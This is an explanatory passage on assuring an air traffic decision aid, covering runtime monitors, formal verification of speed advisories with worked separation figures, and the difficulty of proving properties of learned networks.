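A runtime check, or monitor, is a separate program that checks for danger while the aid is in use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for arguing that a system with such a monitor is safe. The monitor doesn't need information about how the aid reached its advice. For A and B, it could compare A's radar position with the aid's forecast. At 470 knots, A falls behind the forecast by a sixth of a mile each minute. A monitor set to respond to an error of half a mile would raise the alarm after three minutes, more than seven minutes before the aircraft get too close. If B immediately slowed by another 11 knots, the two aircraft would still pass 5 miles apart.

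A more sensitive monitor would respond sooner but raise more false alarms. Blocking the original advisory alone wouldn't have been enough, because the aircraft would have passed only 1.61 miles apart if B had kept its speed.

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Suppose A's speed could be anywhere from 470 to 490 knots, and B's could be up to 5 knots above or below the instructed speed. If r is A's speed divided by B's, the closest approach is

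(84r − 80) / √(r² + 1)

This always increases with r, so the worst case is A at its slowest and B at its fastest, and checking that case covers every other combination. If the instruction is 460 knots, the worst case is 3.45 miles, so the advisory fails. The smallest whole-number reduction that passes is 33 knots, which guarantees at least 5.09 miles but delays B by about 47 seconds instead of 27.

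Proofs about a learned network are much harder because its output doesn't follow such a simple curve. Jia and colleagues cite a survey of methods for proving properties such as robustness to small input changes, and say that some tools can handle networks with millions of neurons. They also recommend established software methods, such as analysing code for bugs without running it and measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised. The obvious equivalent for a network is to measure how many neurons the tests have activated, but researchers disagree about whether that measure is meaningful.

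A proof covers only the conditions written into it. If A slows to 460 knots, slowing B by 33 knots no longer guarantees 5 miles of separation, and the gap could be as small as 3.85 miles. A runtime check can monitor A's speed and withdraw the guarantee as soon as that speed leaves the proven range. The screen could then give a short, easily checked reason: "A below 470 knots, separation no longer assured."
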